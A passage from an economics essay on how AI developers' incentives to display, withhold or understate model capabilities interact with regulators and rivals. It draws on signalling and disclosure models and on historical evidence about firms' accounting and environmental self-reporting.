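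For an AI developer, the two directors could be customers who want a model with few restrictions and officials who want one with many. A public launch is fairly close to the case where both see everything, since officials, customers and journalists can all try the same product. Private briefings are closer to the case where each sees a part. Officials who are told in a briefing that a model is under control may wonder what the sales team is promising customers, and customers may wonder which features the company has agreed to remove. The payoff of 28 is therefore unlikely to last, because it requires that neither audience ever ask what the other has heard.

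The US executive order of June 2026 creates some of this separation. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities, so officials will see results that most customers cannot. There is good reason for the secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks would help attackers. But officials could keep the method secret and publish a short conclusion, so that customers would at least know what officials concluded.

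The case for openness has limits. Bar-Isaac and Deb measure the agent's payoff, not the public's, and they assume that each audience cares about both tasks. When each audience cares only about its own task, they find that giving each what it wants can benefit the agent even if both see everything it does. For example, buyers of a coding assistant may not mind what the developer does for officials as long as the product still writes good code.

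### Safeguards as a second kind of reputation

The regulator in the model dislikes capability only because it expects capability to cause harm. Suppose safeguards remove half of the harm and the regulator knows this. It then minimises (1 − r)m/2 + 5r² by choosing r = m/20. The developer earns 5m(1 − m/20), which peaks at m = 10 instead of 5. At m = 8, the safeguards raise the developer's payoff from 8 to 24.

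If safeguards remove a share s of the harm, the ideal reputation is 5/(1 − s). A developer that doubles its perceived capability must therefore halve the remaining harm per unit of capability to stay at its ideal. The benefit of safeguards is sm²/2, where m is perceived capability, so it grows with the square of m. Safeguards that halve the harm are worth 2.25 to a developer with a perceived capability of 3 and 16 to one with a perceived capability of 8. If they cost 5 to build, only the stronger developer would build them for the sake of lighter regulation.

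However, the regulator has to believe in the safeguards. Suppose a careful developer's safeguards remove half the harm and a careless developer's remove none. If the regulator thinks a developer at 8 is careful with probability p, the developer's payoff is 8 + 16p. In the earlier example, withholding a product raised this probability from 0.5 to 0.8 when few careless developers copied it, and to 0.57 when many did. The payoff would rise from 16 to 20.8 in the first case, but only to about 17.1 in the second. The developer with the most alarming model therefore benefits most from a reputation for care, and also has the most to gain from faking it.

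Safeguards can bring a developer higher revenue as well as regulatory relief. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on another company's AI model and bear costs when it behaves unsafely. These companies will pay higher access fees for a safer model, and competition among them generally leads to more investment in safety. This would make the payoff rise with s even without a regulator.

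Safeguards can also take money or effort away from performance. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two companies in the chain of development that can invest in both performance and safety. It shows that a weak minimum standard can leave the product less safe than no standard would. Other standards leave both companies better off than no regulation, because each can then rely on the other to keep to its plan. So a developer with a strong reputation may prefer a rule that holds its business partners to their share of the safety work, rather than the lowest possible r.

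### What a threshold does

The regulator in the model tightens control slightly with each small rise in m, but real rules often apply only above a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that thresholds are appealing because they keep heavy duties away from most companies and let regulators concentrate on a few. It adds that any threshold is a compromise between what should bring scrutiny and what officials can measure, and that governments must be able to update it quickly.

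Suppose there is no rule when a developer's reputation for capability, m, is below 6, and a rule with a fixed stringency of 0.4 from 6 upward. The developer earns 5m below 6 and 3m from 6 upward. Its earnings drop from almost 30 just below 6 to 18 at 6, and return to 30 only when m reaches 10. If appearing weaker were free, every developer between 6 and 10 would gain by appearing just below 6.

When looking weaker takes effort and tests are noisy, the temptation to do it is much more concentrated near the threshold. *Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters* (Bar-Isaac and Deb, 2012 draft) shows that effort depends on the average slope of the payoff across the beliefs the audience might end up with. With the same values of δ, γ and precision as before, a developer at exactly 6 exerts effort of about 1.1 to look weaker, because a good result could push it over the threshold. A developer at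 8 is unlikely to get back under the threshold, so it exerts effort of about 1.6 to look stronger, whereas under the smooth rule it exerted 1.8 to look weaker. Under a threshold, a regulator worried about companies hiding their abilities would look hardest at those that score just below it.

The temptation to appear below the line also depends on how much stringency rises there. Under the June order, developers are asked to give up to 30 days of early access, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware. If an AI model sells for one year and the wait delays every sale, 90 days is a stringency of about 0.25 and 30 days about 0.08. In the model, with the line still at 6, the longer wait would tempt developers up to about 8 to appear below the line, while the shorter wait would tempt only those up to about 6.5. An AI model with a shorter commercial life would lose a larger share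 of it to the same wait.

A secret threshold further reduces the temptation to look weaker. Suppose the developer thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 8. Its expected payoff is then 24 at m = 8 and peaks at 24.5 at m = 7, so a developer at 8 could gain at most 0.5 by looking slightly weaker. The June order comes close to this case because its benchmark is classified. According to Conner, which models the administration's framework covers was still an open question in October 2026. Secrecy works less well over time, since a company that submits several models learns roughly where the threshold is.

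Some thresholds depend on training compute rather than perceived capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that developers can get frontier-level performance from models below such thresholds, for instance by letting a model do more computing each time it answers. A developer that does this has no need to look weak, because it can show customers its full capability without triggering the rule. In the payoff model, a developer at 8 would then earn the full 40, more than even the two-belief payoff of 28.

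### Which assumptions the result depends on

The developer's payoff still falls under some changes to the model but not under others. Each row of the table below covers a single change to the original model, which has no safeguards.

| Change | Ideal reputation | Payoff at m = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 |
| The government counts benefits worth half of the harm | 10 | 24 |
| Half of the use it restricts moves to an equally harmful foreign system | 10 | 24 |
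| Half of the developer's sales are in a country with no rule | 10 | 24 |
| Harm grows with the square of capability (and is the same as before at m = 5) | 4.1 | 0 |
| The law caps stringency at 0.3 | No peak | 28 |

Governments rarely consider only the harms of AI. In the purpose clause of the June order, published by the White House, President Trump credits America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) reports that when he dropped an earlier version in May, he said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Such a government may see a stronger model as a national asset as well as a danger. If the benefits it sees grow as fast as the harms, it will not restrict the developer at all.

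Other governments may fear extreme cases more than the model's regulator does. In the row where harm grows with the square of capability, the regulator bans everything above about 7, and the best reputation for the developer drops to about 4. The best reputation therefore depends as much on the government's attitude to rare disasters as on the technology, and a developer would have trouble observing that attitude in advance.

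Foreign competition gives the regulator less reason to restrict a system, because a restriction prevents less harm if users switch to one from abroad. A second regulator with laxer rules gives the developer somewhere else to sell. The two have the same effect in the table but may differ in practice. A government that fears foreign rivals could also decide to help its own developers, while one that sees companies leave might copy the laxer rules or try to control exports.

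The legal cap removes the peak in the developer's payoff, because beyond m = 3 the regulator cannot get any stricter and each further point of reputation raises the payoff. Developers should therefore be more willing to demonstrate capabilities where officials have weak legal powers, unless officials can get what they want without legal authority, as they did with the GPT-5.6 request.

Bouvard and Lévy also assume that the developer knows no more about its ability than its audience does. This is doubtful for AI. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) notes that companies usually keep their data, model designs and training methods private, while the regulator must prove that they broke a rule. A developer that knows its ability is 8 when everyone else puts it at 5 already has its ideal reputation and would like to keep it, so its audience can learn little about its real ability from a modest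 demonstration.

Finally, the model has only one developer. Suppose instead that three identical developers face a single rule that depends on their average perceived capability. Each gets the whole benefit of impressing its own customers but bears only a third of the extra stringency it causes. Each will keep building its reputation until all three reach 7.5 and earn about 9.4 each. They would each earn 12.5 if all stayed at 5. A developer may therefore keep giving demonstrations that provoke regulation even when they hurt the industry as a whole. A rule that judges each AI model separately, as the June order does, removes this problem.

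Even without a regulator, competition can also create a peak or a dip in a developer's payoff as its reputation improves. In an example from Bar-Isaac and Deb's 2012 draft, a newcomer competes with a rival whose quality is known to be 1. As the newcomer's perceived quality rises from 0 to 1, its profit falls from 1/9 to zero, because the products become more alike and price competition intensifies. Above 1, its profit rises again. If an AI company seems to lose by catching up with the leader, the cause may be this kind of competition rather than regulation.

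Bouvard and Levy (2018) study certifiers, firms that vouch for the quality of other firms' products. They find that a competing certifier narrows the range over which a stronger reputation hurts the certifier if sellers can hire only one, and widens it if sellers can hire several. Many AI customers buy from several developers, which would suggest that the wider range applies to AI. But the comparison is loose, because a certifier's clients pay to have their own products judged and an AI developer's customers do not.

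## When developers show, hide or stress what their systems can do

After testing a model in private, a developer can publish all the results, only those that suit it, or none. Its choice depends on how customers, officials and rivals will react to the results, and on what they will conclude if it publishes nothing.

### Why silence tends to collapse

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that sellers often gain nothing by withholding information. They assumed that a seller can hide the truth but cannot lie, perhaps because an auditor has checked the figures. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that whatever a seller leaves out would count against the product.

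Suppose there is no regulator and four developers have systems with capabilities of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Each developer earns 5 for every point of capability that customers believe its system has. If all four stay silent, customers assume the average, 5, and each developer earns 25. The developer at 8 can earn 40 by proving its system's capability, so it discloses. The average of the other three is 4, so silence would now earn each of them 20, and the developer at 6 discloses to earn 30. The average of the remaining two is 3, so silence would earn each of them 15, and the developer at 4 discloses to earn 20. Only the developer at 2 stays silent, and customers can infer that its system's capability is 2. Economists call this process unravelling.

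Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) point out in *From Design to Disclosure* that the argument requires every seller to gain from moving the audience's belief in the same direction. The argument also requires the audience to know that the seller has something to disclose.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news whose release would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. One answer is that investors can't tell whether the manager has any news. Suppose that a developer's system is equally likely to have a capability of 2 or 8, and that only half of all developers have tested their systems. Of every 100 developers, the 25 that know their systems are at 8 publish their results. The other 75 stay silent: 50 have not tested their systems, which have an average capability of 5, and 25 know theirs are at 2. Customers therefore estimate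 the capability of a silent developer's system at 4. A developer that knows its system is at 2 earns 20 by staying silent, twice what it would earn by disclosing the result.

If 90 of the 100 have tested, a silent developer gets only about 12.7, because few silent developers have the excuse of not having tested. Officials can safely assume that a leading AI developer has run the well-known benchmarks, but they know much less about whether it has looked for a dangerous ability that nobody has yet described. Dye's reason for silence therefore probably matters most for new kinds of danger.

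### How a regulator can make silence last

Now suppose everyone knows that the developer has tested its system, and the model includes the regulator again. The payoff is then 5m(1 − m/10), where m is perceived capability. The system's capability is still equally likely to be 2 or 8.

| | Developer at 2 earns | Developer at 8 earns |
|---|---|---|
| No regulator, it discloses | 10 | 40 |
| No regulator, both types silent | 25 | 25 |
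| Regulator, it discloses | 8 | 8 |
| Regulator, both types silent | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Without a regulator, a developer with a capability of 8 discloses it, earning 40 instead of 25. With a regulator, developers at 2 and 8 both prefer to stay silent. Disclosure would make the developer at 2 look weak to customers, and it would subject the developer at 8 to a regulatory stringency of 0.8. If both stay silent, each is taken for a developer at 5, which is the best reputation to have.

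The regulator sets a stringency of 0.5 for everyone, instead of the 0.2 it would have chosen for the weak system and the 0.8 for the strong one. Its average loss, which counts both harm and forgone use, rises from 3.3 to 3.75.

Disclosure also remains an equilibrium if customers and officials take silence as proof of the worst case, a capability of 8. A silent developer would then earn 8, the same as by disclosing, and would have no reason to hide. But this equilibrium is fragile, because if customers and officials thought that even one silent developer in ten was at 2, they would estimate a silent developer's capability at 7.4, and the developer would earn about 9.6 by staying silent.

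Ali and colleagues study this kind of situation in general, including the case of a buyer facing a monopolist. If she proves how much she would pay, he will charge her that amount, so she never gains from telling him everything. They find that when full revelation never benefits the informed side, and some further conditions hold, the possible equilibria range from complete disclosure to complete silence. Theory then gives no prediction of whether developers will disclose. Much depends on what officials have come to expect, and an official who merely announces that she will treat silence as guilt may not be believed, since she would regret following through if most silent developers were harmless.

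Silence is less stable when some developers' actual capability is already close to the ideal reputation. Suppose the two possible capabilities are 5 and 8. If both types of developer stay silent, each has a reputation of 6.5 and a payoff of about 11.4, but a developer at 5 can raise its payoff to 12.5 by proving its capability. Only developers at 8 then remain silent, and their payoff falls to 8. Here unravelling starts with the moderately capable developer, which wants officials to know that it isn't the dangerous one. A regulator that wants to learn about the strongest systems could therefore begin by making it easy for developers of moderate systems to prove that their systems are moderate.

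### Choosing what to stress

Most developers publish only part of what they know about their systems. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) opens with a firm showing an investor an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast and an impressive demonstration of its technology. The firm chose what to show, as an AI developer chooses which test results to publish. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau et al., 2026) notes that unravelling is often incomplete in practice, and that AI suppliers can advertise favourable benchmarks while underreporting limitations and safety risks. In the payoff model, a developer would profit most by stressing the abilities customers pay for and saying little about those that worry officials.

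Partial information about AI systems can still help people choose between them. Erlei and colleagues had participants choose among ten AI systems for tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. Some participants saw nothing about the systems' quality, while others saw an accuracy score but not a second score for the quality of the data. The accuracy score helped people avoid bad systems, though less so when bad systems were common. However, the experimenters decided which score to show, and a developer that picks its own scores would probably leave its audience less well informed.

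A developer may also keep quiet about good news because announcing it would look needy. Harbaugh and To (2005) show that when the audience has its own information about the senders, the worst sender with good news gains the most from announcing it. They tested this by looking at when university teachers call themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course syllabi. A leading developer might skip an easy benchmark for the same reason, so its silence is weak evidence about what its system can do. It might even welcome a rule that makes every developer publish the score, because publishing would then not look like boasting.

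### Why a developer may want stricter rules

In the cases so far, a stricter rule has only hurt the developer. But if the rule hurts rivals more, the developer may want to provoke it. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) shows how this can work with two firms and a government that wants the best for society but doesn't know how much a cleaner technology costs.

Two firms know what it costs to adopt a clean technology, and one can adopt it more cheaply than the other. At first the government thinks the cost is probably too high and imposes no rule. The more efficient firm then adopts the technology voluntarily. The government infers that compliance is cheap and requires both firms to adopt the technology, which raises the rival's costs by more than the efficient firm's.

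In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, each firm earns a profit of 100 without a rule. If compliance is cheap, the rule raises the efficient firm's profit to 156 and cuts its rival's to 25, and adopting early costs the efficient firm nothing. If compliance is expensive, the efficient firm would still earn 127 under a rule, but only 56 while it complied alone. It would therefore give up 44 now to gain 27 later. Complying early as a bluff is profitable only if the period after the rule matters at least 1.65 times as much as the period before it, for instance because it lasts longer. A firm with high costs may then sometimes bluff, and the government may sometimes impose a rule that does more harm than good.

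The mechanism works only under four conditions. The efficient firm must gain from the rule even though its own costs rise, and the rule must be one that benefits society only if compliance is cheap. The government must be unwilling to impose the rule based only on what it already believes, and the firm must care enough about future profits. Denicolò accepts that these conditions are restrictive, but gives two cases that seem to fit. The oil company Arco developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and then supported California's 1992 fuel rules, which the industry association opposed. The chemical company DuPont broke with other makers of chlorofluorocarbons, gases that damage the ozone layer, and lobbied for tighter limits while it held patents on substitutes.

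An AI developer could do something similar by showing that it can test a model thoroughly, restrict its release and build working safeguards. In Denicolò's model, the government already knows how harmful the dirty technology is and is unsure only about the cost of replacing it. Officials regulating AI are unsure about both the harm and the cost, so a developer that announces a dangerous model along with safeguards that contain it could persuade them that a rule is needed and that companies can afford to comply. The developer would profit only if its rivals found the rule harder to meet, as a small company without a safety team might.

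Critics have accused Anthropic of seeking rules for its own gain. That motive is hard to prove, because a company that sincerely thought its industry dangerous would also show that precautions are possible and ask for them to be compulsory. A stricter rule that follows voluntary precautions doesn't prove it either. Other economists explain such precautions as an attempt to prevent regulation, and the rule may follow because the attempt failed. Denicolò suggests looking at whether the firm welcomes the rule, since a firm trying to prevent it would prefer no rule. This test can rule out an attempt to prevent regulation, but it can't show whether the firm acted out of self-interest or concern.

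A firm that can comply cheaply may also have reason to hide it. *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* argues that such a firm may take no stronger precautions than its competitors. Stronger precautions would further reduce the risk of regulation, but they would also reveal that the firm can afford a strict rule, and the regulator might then allow it less flexibility. An AI developer with unusually cheap safeguards would have to weigh this against the advantage of a strict rule that harms its rivals.

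### When rivals learn how close the race is

Rival developers and foreign governments see demonstrations too. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each starts with some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety level. If a state wins with a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that hits both states equally.

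In the model, a state's capabilities may be unknown to everyone, known only to that state, or public. The first case is never more dangerous than the second, because a state that doesn't know its own strength can't tell whether cutting corners would help, while a state that knows it is weak has a reason to take that risk. This result isn't an argument against testing AI systems, since states in the model learn only how strong they are, whereas a real test can also reveal a hazard that the developer could then fix.

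Making capabilities public reduces competition if the states discover that they are far apart, because the leader can be careful and still expect to win, while the laggard has little chance of catching up. If they discover that they are close, both cut safety sharply. Suppose the better performer always wins, and each state values winning at 1, a rival's victory at 0.1 and a disaster at 0. A leader with a capability lead of 0.9 then chooses full safety, while one with a lead of 0.45 accepts a 50 per cent chance of disaster and one with a lead of 0.09 accepts a 90 per cent chance.

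Which effect is stronger depends on how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. In the main numerical example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, public information becomes more dangerous than private information once a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65 per cent chance of winning. If luck matters more, so that the same lead gives a lower chance, public information is safer.

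Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production without proving it. The United States believed it was far behind and built quickly, and by 1961 had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about the real gap might have prevented this buildup. The satellite Sputnik, by contrast, was a real demonstration by a close rival, and it set off the space race. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and provoked no race.

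These cases show that the model's logic is plausible, but they don't test it. Khrushchev's boast and Sputnik's launch came in the same month, and the United States sped up its missile and satellite programmes. It is hard to separate the effects of the boast and the satellite on either response.

For AI, the model suggests that a demonstration's effect on oversight may depend on what it reveals about the country's lead over foreign rivals. A government that learns its developers are far ahead can impose strict rules without losing the lead. If it learns that the lead is small, it may decide against strict rules for fear of falling behind, however dangerous the system looks.

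### When internal progress stays hidden

Companies can respond to each other's progress over time, and this changes the case for openness. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), examines when companies would do this without government help.

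In the model, two firms choose how fast to develop, on a scale from 0 to 1 (full speed), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, which is less than 1. If the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves to safety knowledge. In the basic model, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing is the only equilibrium when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

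Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's internal capability becomes visible, earns profits and creates risk only after a lag, L. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it never catches up. If g is 0.5 and L is 0.5, the lead is 0.25. With one set of values from the paper, that lead raises the firm's profits by about 28 per cent until a disaster occurs.

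The longest lag that still allows pacing depends on the risk. With the same values and a constant risk of disaster whenever capability is ahead of safety, the formula in the paper gives:

| Disaster rate while ahead of safety | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing is impossible |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

The units don't correspond to real lengths of time, but the pattern is useful. Hidden progress matters most when the danger is serious enough to make restraint possible but not so serious that each firm would hold back whatever the other did. In this middle range, each firm will hold back only if it can quickly see that the other is doing so, so both can gain from letting an outside evaluator monitor their internal work. Monitoring makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing remains a possible outcome at every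 lag.

This seems to contradict the finding that close rivals become more reckless when they can see each other. But the states in that earlier model choose their safety level only once, so information about a close rival can only affect how hard they compete. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model choose repeatedly and can punish a rival that speeds up, a threat that works because they can see each other. AI developers release models often enough to change course, so the repeated model probably fits them better, though less so if one company expected its next system to decide the race.

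### Rules that reduce the reward for hiding

If testing is required, developers can't claim they had nothing to disclose. If officials also see the results, developers at 2 and 8 can no longer both stay silent. The regulator's average loss falls from 3.75 back to 3.3, so in the model a test is worth up to 0.45 per developer to the regulator. But each developer's payoff drops from 12.5 to 8, so developers have good reason to oppose such a rule, or to comply in a way that gives officials less information than it should.

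A developer that cannot avoid a test may still want a low score. Suppose a developer whose system has an ability of 8 can get officials to believe it is 5, while customers learn the real ability by using the product. The developer's payoff is 5 × 8 × 0.5 = 20, compared with 8 if officials know the truth, so understating the result is worth 12. If officials discover one understatement in four and take away the gain, they must also impose a penalty of more than 36 to make honesty the better choice. If they discover half, a penalty of just over 12 is enough. Better detection can replace very large fines, which a government may be unable to collect or unwilling to impose.

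Customers soon notice if a model writes much better code than its official score implies, but they may never notice a dangerous ability that they have no wish to use. The understatements that matter most to officials may therefore be the ones customers are least likely to detect. Officials cannot solve the problem by marking up every score, because that would give honest developers a reason to understate too, as in Bouvard and Lévy's model.

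A regulator may also not know what a developer believes about the risks. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show why this is a problem for taxes. Suppose a release would earn a developer 20 and might cause damage of 100. Society puts the chance of damage at 30 per cent, and the developer puts it at 10 per cent. If the tax equals the actual damage, the developer expects to pay only 10, so it releases a product that society expects to do more harm than good. Limited liability makes this worse, since a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its means.

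Charging the developer in advance, based on the officials' own estimate of the damage, helps with the final release. But an optimistic developer would still run too large a trial because it thinks a good result is more likely. To correct this, officials would have to adjust the charge to each developer's beliefs, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a scheme with two stages. The regulator first either approves a full release or limits the developer to a trial with a set number of users. After seeing the trial's results, it approves the product or orders its withdrawal. Suppose a trial with 1,000 users would be certain to show how harmful the system is, and one with 250 would have a 50 per cent chance. Suppose also that, relative to the harm done during the trial, the regulator values this information half as much as the developer does.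 Their formula can then give an ideal trial of 1,000 users for the developer but 250 for the regulator, which sets the limit at 250.

The scheme works without anyone observing the developer's beliefs, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society. Each therefore wants a trial at least as large as the regulator allows and runs it up to the limit. A developer gains nothing by pretending to be more or less worried than it is, since its stated beliefs affect neither the limit nor the final decision.

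The assumptions about the trial are more doubtful. The model assumes that trial results are public, so a developer cannot hide or understate them. In practice, the scheme would need outside testers, or at least penalties for misleading results. The model also assumes that the regulator can undo a release, which is impossible once a developer has published an AI model for anyone to download. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that harms are hard to measure, that compliance could be expensive, and that large firms could shape the rules in their favor.

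Existing AI rules contain parts of this scheme. The US order of June 2026 provides for early access but does not let officials refuse a release after a bad result. The EU's AI Act allows withdrawal but does not require companies to wait for approval after a limited trial.

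## How firms in older industries behave when regulators are watching

If governments restrict firms more when the firms look strong, some firms should try to look weaker. Accounting researchers have looked for this behaviour since 1978, when Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman proposed the political-cost hypothesis, that firms understate their success when governments might act against them. Bleibtreu, Königsgruber and Lanzi (2022) summarise the reasoning in *Financial Reporting and Corporate Political Connections*. Watts and Zimmerman saw politics as a competition for wealth in which the competitors use company accounts as evidence. Managers know this, so they choose the accounting methods that benefit their firms most.

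Watts and Zimmerman expected large firms to understate their profits most, because size makes a firm visible to politicians. But large firms differ from small ones in many other ways that affect their accounts. Later researchers therefore studied times when particular firms had an unusual reason to appear less profitable.

### Finding profits that look too low

Accruals are the difference between a firm's reported profit and the cash it takes in. They include sales that customers have not yet paid for, wear on machinery, and money set aside for debts that may go bad. The firm's operations almost entirely determine some accruals, while others depend on a manager's judgement.

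Suppose a steelmaker takes in 100 in cash. Its customers owe it 10 more than last year and its machinery has lost 30 in value, so its accruals are −20 and its profit is 80. If the manager also sets aside 8 for debts that customers will almost certainly pay, profit drops to 72. An outsider cannot see that the 8 was unnecessary. Researchers therefore estimate what a firm's accruals would normally be and treat the rest as the manager's choice, or "discretionary". A typical version is

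accruals = b × change in sales + c × fixed assets + remainder

Here b reflects that customers owe a growing firm more, and c reflects that a firm with more machinery has more of it wearing out. The remainder estimates discretionary accruals, and would be −8 for the steelmaker if the model worked perfectly.

Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, tested whether firms seeking protection from imports lowered their reported profits. The US International Trade Commission investigates whether imports are harming a domestic industry, and low profits help to show harm. Jones modeled each firm's normal accruals over time, allowing for changes in economic conditions, and then tested across firms whether actual accruals differed from the estimates. In the year the commission completed its investigation, accruals lowered reported income by more than the models predicted.

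The timing fits the hypothesis, but firms that ask for protection are often in real trouble, which gives them honest reasons to write off stock and expect unpaid bills. Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh show that accruals do not rise linearly with growth, and that tests which ignore growth and performance find manipulation too often.

In *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe*, Godsell, Welker and Zhang (2017) studied European Union firms that started antidumping cases, which can lead to tariffs on goods that foreign rivals sell at unfairly low prices. The firms lowered their reported income around the start of a case, and they lowered it more when accounting data directly affected the size of the tariff. Real financial trouble is a less convincing explanation here, because it would produce that difference only if the worst-hit firms also happened to be the ones whose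 accounts mattered most.

### Firms with reason to fear success

The firms Jones studied wanted the government's help. An AI developer worried about stricter rules is more like the firms in Cahan (1992), *The Effect of Antitrust Investigations on Discretionary Accruals*. US antitrust agencies had argued in court that very high accounting profits were a sign of monopoly. For 48 firms that the agencies had investigated, Cahan estimated discretionary accruals over 15 years and found that they were lower during the investigations than in other years. Accruals did not change in a matched group of firms that the agencies did not investigate, so a recession or a change in accounting rules is unlikely to be the cause.

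These firms were probably not in distress, since the complaint was that they earned too much. However, a firm facing a monopoly case may sensibly set aside money for lawyers and penalties, which also lowers its profit. The matched firms had no reason to do this.

Some of the chemical industry evidence that Bleibtreu and colleagues review is less open to this objection. Chemical firms made accounting choices that lowered their reported income at the height of the debate over a 1980 US law on toxic waste, before anyone owed money under it. After a chemical leak in India, firms that had disclosed more about their environmental record lowered their reported earnings less than firms that had disclosed little. This may be because firms with a reputation for care have less need to hide their profits, or because firms that are open about pollution are also more honest in their accounts.

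These findings show how firms behaved, but not whether they fooled officials. Bleibtreu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to think that the gains from hiding are limited. In their model, officials adjust policy less in response to a report they suspect the firm has manipulated, so a report has less influence on policy when the firm has more to gain from misleading them.

Firms can also build political connections through donations, lobbying or hiring former officials, and the evidence is mixed on how these connections affect their accounts and the scrutiny they receive. In a draft paper, Bleibtreu, Königsgruber and Yang (2026) cite one study in which connected firms met more lenient enforcement by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and another in which they were more likely to receive letters from it questioning their filings. Both findings could be true, because an agency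 can ask a firm more questions and still punish it less. AI developers that regularly brief officials are also connected in this sense, so lenient treatment after a demonstration may be due more to the relationship than to the demonstration.

### A pledge and the inspections that followed

The best evidence on whether regulators reward firms for displaying good conduct comes from pollution control. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the 33/50 programme, which asked firms to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The EPA invited roughly 10,000 firms, and about 1,300 joined. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* explained that firms were free to break their pledges. The EPA said that it would not relax its oversight of those that took part.

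*Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) tests whether members received lenient treatment anyway. The study follows 319 manufacturing firms with 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995 and counts inspections and enforcement actions under the Clean Air Act. Its estimates control for each plant's earlier emissions and violations, firm size, industry and local conditions. The table shows the estimated effect of membership in each year. "Uncertain" means the true effect could easily be zero.

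| Year | Number of inspections | Chance of an enforcement action |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | +3% (uncertain) | −31% |
| 1993 | −26% | −18% (uncertain) |
| 1994 | −16% (uncertain) | −17% (uncertain) |
| 1995 | −37% | −44% |

A second method, based only on whether a plant was inspected at all in a given year, puts the 1995 fall at 26 per cent. The estimates hold emissions constant, so they suggest that regulators rewarded membership itself. Lower emissions reduced members' inspections by roughly another 6 per cent.

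The result depends heavily on these adjustments. In the raw data, the average number of inspections per plant rose by about the same amount for members and non-members. Innes and Sam attribute this to members being much larger and regulators increasing their inspections of large firms in those years. But even without adjustment, the share of plants inspected at least once in a year fell from 32 to 30 per cent among members and rose from 25 to 28 per cent among non-members.

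Firms that regulators were already watching were more likely to join. In 1989–90, 42 per cent of members had faced an enforcement action, compared with 10 per cent of non-members. With other factors held constant, an earlier action raised the chance of joining by about 12 percentage points. This fits the idea that firms joined to win goodwill. It also makes the effect of joining harder to measure, because a firm that joins after an unusually bad run with inspectors would probably have had a calmer few years anyway. Innes and Sam tested for hidden differences between members and non-members that might explain the fall and found none, though such tests can miss some differences.

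It is less clear that members deserved the leniency. Innes and Sam estimate that membership reduced releases by more than 45 per cent of members' 1990 level, mostly in the first year. But they note that an earlier study by Khanna and Damon put the reduction below 19 per cent, and that Vidovic and Khanna found no effect after allowing for changes over time. If Vidovic and Khanna were right, regulators relaxed enforcement in return for a promise that did little to reduce releases.

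### When firms report their own violations

Reporting its own violation demands more of a firm than making a pledge, because the firm has to pay for internal checks and admit that it broke the law. Under the EPA's Audit Policy, which began in 1995, the agency reduces or waives the penalty if a firm finds a violation through its own checks, reports it promptly, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another. A careless firm has more to lose by drawing attention to itself, so self-reporting could signal care in Spence's sense.

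EPA staff disagreed about how to interpret a firm's decision to report its own violations. One inspector told Toffel and Short (*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, 2008) that she would be less suspicious of a firm that reported itself, while another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes mistakes in one area probably makes them in others.

To see what regulators did, Toffel and Short compared 688 facilities that reported violations with facilities that did not, in a sample of 19,986. They matched each reporting facility with others in the same industry that had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. They then followed both groups for up to five years after the report and compared how they changed. They also looked at accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank, to find out whether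 the reporting facilities had become more careful.

| Facilities that reported a violation | Inspections | Accidental releases |
|---|---|---|
| All | −17% | −20% |
| Clean recent record | −23% | −23% |
| Recent violations or enforcement actions | No clear change | No clear change |

Facilities averaged about 0.35 fewer accidental releases a year than the 1.7 they had averaged before. Inspectors therefore seem to have relaxed only where facilities improved. In the published version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011) likewise concluded that the lighter enforcement appeared warranted.

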